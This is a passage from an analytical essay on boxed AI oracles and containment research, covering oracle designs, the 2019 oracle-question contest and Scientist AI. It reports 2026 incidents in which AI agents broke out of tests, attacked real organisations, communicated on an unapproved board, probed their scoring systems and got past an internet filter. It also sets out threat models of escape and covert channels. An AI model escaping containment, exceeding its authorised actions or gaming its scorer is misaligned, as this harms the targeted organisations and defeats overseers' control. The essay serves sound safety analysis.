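If the chance of escape through a side channel is 50%, the same design cuts the total only from 60% to 50%. The result is just as correct, but much less useful. The case for assuming the box therefore depends on the relative size of the two risks, which nobody had measured in 2017. (It also depends on the risks being separate, and a leak can give an oracle a motive to escape that it would otherwise lack.)

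The Oxford group, which included Armstrong, had concluded in 2012 that people probably knew how to build a secure box and that keeping the AI from manipulating people was the harder problem. Anyone who believed this could reasonably assume a secure box and work on making the oracle's answers safe.

Studying the answers separately also reveals problems that no box would solve. In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) consider an oracle that knows far more than the people it advises and wants to help one of them, the defender, against an attacker. The oracle can't tell the two apart, so the attacker can read any advice it gives.

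In one of their games, a treasure is in one of two places and each player searches one. If only one player finds it, that player gets 1 and the other gets 0. Otherwise, each gets 0.5. Without advice, each player can expect 0.5. If only the defender learned the location, she could expect 0.75. If the oracle tells them both, her expectation is 0.5 again.

The oracle can even make the defender worse off. In another game, she is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the oracle can publicly prove which. Without an oracle, the attacker makes a minor attack, and she gets 2 in either case. An oracle on her side will always announce that she is strong when she is, because this deters the attacker. When the oracle is silent, the attacker therefore infers that she is weak and launches a major attack. She gets 3 when strong and −10 when weak, so her average falls from 2 to −3.5. To prevent this, the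 oracle would have to commit in advance to saying nothing, and Mattsson and colleagues assume that it can't.

The main theorem concerns large games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The attacker may be unable to work out his best strategy from scratch, but once he knows the defender's, he can find his own by solving a set of linear equations. So if he can calculate at least as well as the defender, advice that always lets her find her best strategy also lets him find his.

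Nothing escapes in any of these games, so a stronger box would not change the results. Those results support Armstrong and O'Rourke's method of assuming the box is secure and looking for what can still go wrong.

Their positive claims are harder to defend. Armstrong and O'Rourke treat the oracle as arbitrarily intelligent, reasoning that a solution to the hardest case also covers easier ones. But they also assume a perfect box, which is the easiest case, and a solution that relies on one may not work with a weaker box. In their model, the oracle can find words that would persuade its keepers to release it, yet it can't find a bug in the software around it. They conclude that their designs could work for oracles of every ability level, up to potential superintelligences. An ordinary locked room might be secure enough for a weak forecaster, but a superintelligence would be as good at looking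 for flaws in the box as at choosing its words.

### Who was going to build the box?

Leaving the security of the box to other researchers works only if someone takes it on. In July 2017, four months before the oracle paper, Babcock and colleagues saw encouraging progress on stopping an AI from tricking its operators, but wrote that "essentially no work has been done" on stopping it from tampering with data and hacking its way to the internet. They still expected cybersecurity tools to reduce the risk substantially once someone applied them.

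The two groups were also relying on each other. Babcock and colleagues saw containment as a way to test AI systems while other researchers worked out how to give them safe goals. Armstrong and O'Rourke worked on the goals and assumed a secure box. Their plans did not match, because the containment researchers were planning a laboratory for testing unfinished systems, while the oracle designers needed a box that would hold during regular use, including the months a validator might spend waiting for an outcome.

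Armstrong and O'Rourke cite the containment literature in their abstract and introduction, mostly for definitions and for the danger of persuasion:

- They take the definition of an oracle from *The AGI Containment Problem*.
- They credit Yampolskiy with the proposal to confine an AI to a single output channel.
- They cite *Thinking inside the box* for ways an oracle might talk its way out, such as bribery, blackmail and pretended kindness.
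- They cite Alfonseca and colleagues for the claim that a very intelligent oracle might be very good at manipulating people, although the main result of that paper is about the halting problem.
- They cite the 2017 guidelines next to the words "even assuming the boxing is perfect".

The last citation is the strangest, because those guidelines report critical flaws in every major sandbox product the researchers examined, which is good reason to doubt the assumption of a secure box. Armstrong and O'Rourke may have cited them only to tell readers where to learn about boxing. The oracle paper does not use the guidelines' list of threats, their levels of containment or their search for software flaws.

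Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter went further and designed a box, which they considered "well within the budget of a nation or a large company". They credited the Oxford work on oracles as an influence on BoMAI, but derived the room itself from physics. Their appendix on the room cites only the popular science writer Randall Munroe, for how rarely a human body stops a neutrino.

By 2020 there was still little work on how to build a secure box. Pittman and Hanks (2020), in *Detecting Synthetic Phenomenology in a Contained Artificial General Intelligence*, wrote that "there are no practical containment solutions" and that no branch of cybersecurity could provide one. They assumed a container themselves in order to ask how anyone could tell whether an AI inside it was conscious. They pointed out that a barrier between the AI and the world also separates the AI from the researchers' instruments. They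 also objected that existing work treats an AI as either fully contained or not contained at all. They suggested keeping the AI in a kind of slowed time, permanently in our past, but admitted that this was entirely theoretical.

Cryptographers also prove results that depend on unproven assumptions, such as the assumption that nobody can quickly find the prime factors of a very large number. This works well because the assumption is precise and anyone can try to break it. "The boxing is perfect" is too vague for an engineer to build to or test. Cohen and colleagues are more precise. They ask for a room from which the operator can send no more than a chosen number of bits in an episode. An engineer could work towards that, and a critic could look for a way to send one more bit. Their assumption was therefore the more reasonable of the two, even though their proof needs a room that lets nothing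 out.

### A thousand dollars for good questions

Armstrong's 2019 contest gives some idea of which problems people interested in oracles were trying to solve. On 31 July he offered $1,000 for questions that would be both safe and useful to ask an oracle: $350 for the best question for a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best one for a low-bandwidth oracle, and $300 for other entries, mainly interesting ideas that didn't quite work. In the announcement, *Contest*, he described an oracle as an AI "confined to a sandbox of some sort" and then turned to the danger of its answers.

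The contest closed at the end of August. Armstrong announced the winners on 17 June 2020 in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*:

| Prize | Winner | Idea |
|---|---|---|
| $350 (counterfactual oracle) | Wei Dai | Have the oracle predict what people would have produced if they had done some difficult work themselves |
| $350 (low-bandwidth oracle, joint winners) | Wei Dai | Ask where to find evidence of a serious crime |
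| | William_S | Ask which possible criticism of a plan for safe AI most deserves attention |
| $150 | cousin_it | A hostile future AI could send messages back through a chain of oracles |
| $50 | Evan Hubinger | Score the oracle against a person who can consult it on smaller questions |
| $50 | Paul Christiano | A critique of Hubinger's idea |
| $25 | Gurkenglas | Use an oracle to measure how predictable history was |
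| $25 | romeostevensit | A long outline of issues about oracles |

None of the winning ideas is about securing the box. The flaw that earned cousin_it $150 concerns messages that come from outside the box. The closest is an outline in the thread that appears to be romeostevensit's. It lists the questions of how to think about the points where someone could attack a question-answering system and how hackers get more information through a restricted channel, but it contains no answers to them.

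The answer in the crime entry is also low-bandwidth only in a loose sense. The oracle names a point on the Earth's surface and a kind of place to look there, such as a basement or a browser history. The police search there, and the oracle's reward depends on how serious a crime they uncover. If the list divided the world's land into squares ten metres wide, it would contain about 1.5 trillion locations. Choosing one conveys about 40 bits, and nobody could check in advance that every location was safe to name.

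Other entrants did think about security. One wanted to ask the oracle for the smallest number of bits it would need to seriously harm humanity if it were malevolent. This is close to *K*, the length of the shortest dangerous message, which Armstrong and O'Rourke had given no way to estimate. But an oracle that wanted permission to send longer messages would have a reason to exaggerate the number.

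Another exchange was about people breaking into the box. An entrant who wanted a counterfactual oracle to predict crimes warned that it could not usefully predict a crime that disabled the oracle or its scoring system. A commenter suggested a box that destroys itself if anyone tampers with it after an erasure, in which case the oracle gets a reward set in advance. The entrant replied that the oracle would then have no reason to predict the attack, so the keepers would get no warning.

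The thread also shows how easily people can take "safe if boxed" to mean "safe". One entrant asked only that the oracles not accidentally consume the world while working out an answer, and wrote "no other precautions necessary". For a question about mathematical proofs, the same person argued that trustworthy hardware was hardly an extra requirement, since anyone who had built an oracle safely must already have it. A much more cautious entrant proposed several oracles with no information about the outside world, a program to delete any answers that disagreed, and further oracles to check for hidden messages, and compared the whole arrangement to lighting a campfire with a nuclear weapon.

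Even an argument about incentives could depend on the box being secure. Wei Dai suggested in *Contest* that an oracle could not make the next oracle's question easier, because each question would come with a full record of what had happened before. He then withdrew the suggestion because the earlier oracle might break out of its box and give the later one a false record.

This is only weak evidence about where researchers put their effort. Armstrong asked for questions, so it makes sense that he got them, and $1,000 is a very small research budget. But he also invited details of the physical setup and set aside money for ideas that didn't quite work. Someone who explained why the sandbox would fail could have received that money.

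### The sandboxes of 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, and they were supposed to stay inside the test. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), published by OpenAI, OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them.

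METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own review on 26 August. It found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to METR to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring system worked, not to steal the answers.

OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it also reported holding back its largest planned training run until 28 August.

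Anthropic had similar failures. It disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. It announced in a 31 August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had halted external tests of hacking ability and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September.

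On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got past a filter on its internet access and asked an outside chatbot a question. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI stopped the run. OpenAI also announced a pause in all other tool-based training, testing and use of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents in the summer, when agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

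At the end of September, Reuters relayed a report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute shows how often a model may cross such limits. The institute gave an early version of GPT-6 Astra a simulated network, with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web reported that the model attacked targets outside its assignment, without being asked, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. Because the network was simulated, no real organisation was at risk, which was the advantage Chalmers saw in virtual worlds.

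### Would a sealed oracle have stayed inside?

These systems were very different from the forecaster in the water company's basement. They had tools and could run software. OpenAI's agents in July were working on a hacking test, and Anthropic's tests were misconfigured. A machine with no network connection cannot get past a network filter, so the failures of 2026 do not show that a sealed concrete room would fail to contain an AI.

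They do show how far a real box can differ from the one its owners have in mind. Babcock and colleagues had worried in 2017 that if a secure container was a nuisance to set up, a researcher might break an important protection to get around a limitation. A theorem about a secure box doesn't account for the people who have to configure and maintain it, possibly under a deadline.

The delay is also worrying. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers a week after the attack ended and four days after the victim disclosed it. BoMAI's room is supposed to erase the computer's memory as soon as a pressure sensor detects a breach, but such a sensor helps only with the kinds of breach its builders thought of. An oracle that gets out unnoticed for a week would have plenty of time to copy itself.

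The number of agents matters too. The oracle papers usually discuss one system, or a few in sequence, but a company may run thousands at once. Suppose each run has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of the box. If the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,200 succeeds is about 70%. If the agents can share what they find, one success may let them all out.

Several oracle proposals also rely on isolating copies from each other. The Oxford group wanted to compare answers from oracles that could not communicate. Two low-bandwidth oracles can also combine safe answers into a dangerous message. The agents in July had a way to communicate that the people running them had not approved. An oracle without tools would find this much harder, but copies that share a computer might still use covert channels of the kind Lampson described in 1973.

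METR's account of the motive is especially relevant to the counterfactual oracle, whose safety depends on the oracle being unable to reach its validator. The validator plays the same role in that design as a scoring system does in a test. If METR is right, hundreds of agents tried to find out how their scorer worked and attacked a real company in the process. This doesn't show that a forecaster would do the same, but it makes an attack on the validator harder to dismiss as purely theoretical.

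Unlike in the feared case, the companies in these incidents survived their mistakes and had time to change their procedures, which is encouraging. Babcock and colleagues wanted containment research to start early because many predicted scenarios "do not allow second chances".

### Removing the goals instead

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of oracle in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would have no goals of its own. Its world model would produce theories to explain the available data, and a second part would use those theories to answer questions. Both would track their uncertainty. Bengio and colleagues call this approach safe by design because the system is supposed to explain the world and not to act in it.

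The proposal therefore relies much less on containment than the earlier designs. The counterfactual oracle and BoMAI both try to get a reward, and a suitable leak could give either of them a reason to escape. If Bengio and colleagues can build a system with no goals, it will have no motive to escape even if the box leaks.

Scientist AI could not work from a sealed room in one of its proposed uses, as a guardrail for AI agents. In that role, it would estimate whether an agent's action would be harmful so that dangerous actions could be blocked. At the water company, it would have to see every command an agent was about to send to the sluices and be able to stop it in time. The system would then affect the world without a person reading its answers first, so its safety would depend on its estimates being honest and accurate.

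Mattsson and colleagues doubt that such an oracle would remain only an oracle. They ask why a system that capable would not act directly in the world or try to change its containment. Bengio and colleagues can reply that it would have no goal that such actions could serve, but this depends on training producing a system without goals. Christiano made the same point about the counterfactual oracle when he asked for an argument that training will actually find a model with the desired property. A system trained only to explain data might still acquire goals, and its keepers would have little protection if they had assumed it had no goals and so used no box.

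Mattsson and colleagues also ask whether there could be only one such oracle, since building the first would show others that it was possible. They might not want a system without goals. They also might not need to build their own, because a person can turn an oracle into an agent by supplying the goal and carrying out its answers. One entry in Armstrong's contest proposed that the user do this by repeatedly asking the oracle what a committee of people would recommend doing next, and then doing it.

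Scientist AI would therefore still need protection, but mainly from people who wanted to steal or misuse it. Its developers would have to guard the model and control who could query it. Mattsson and colleagues note that AI companies already do some of this when they at first release their most advanced models only to approved users.
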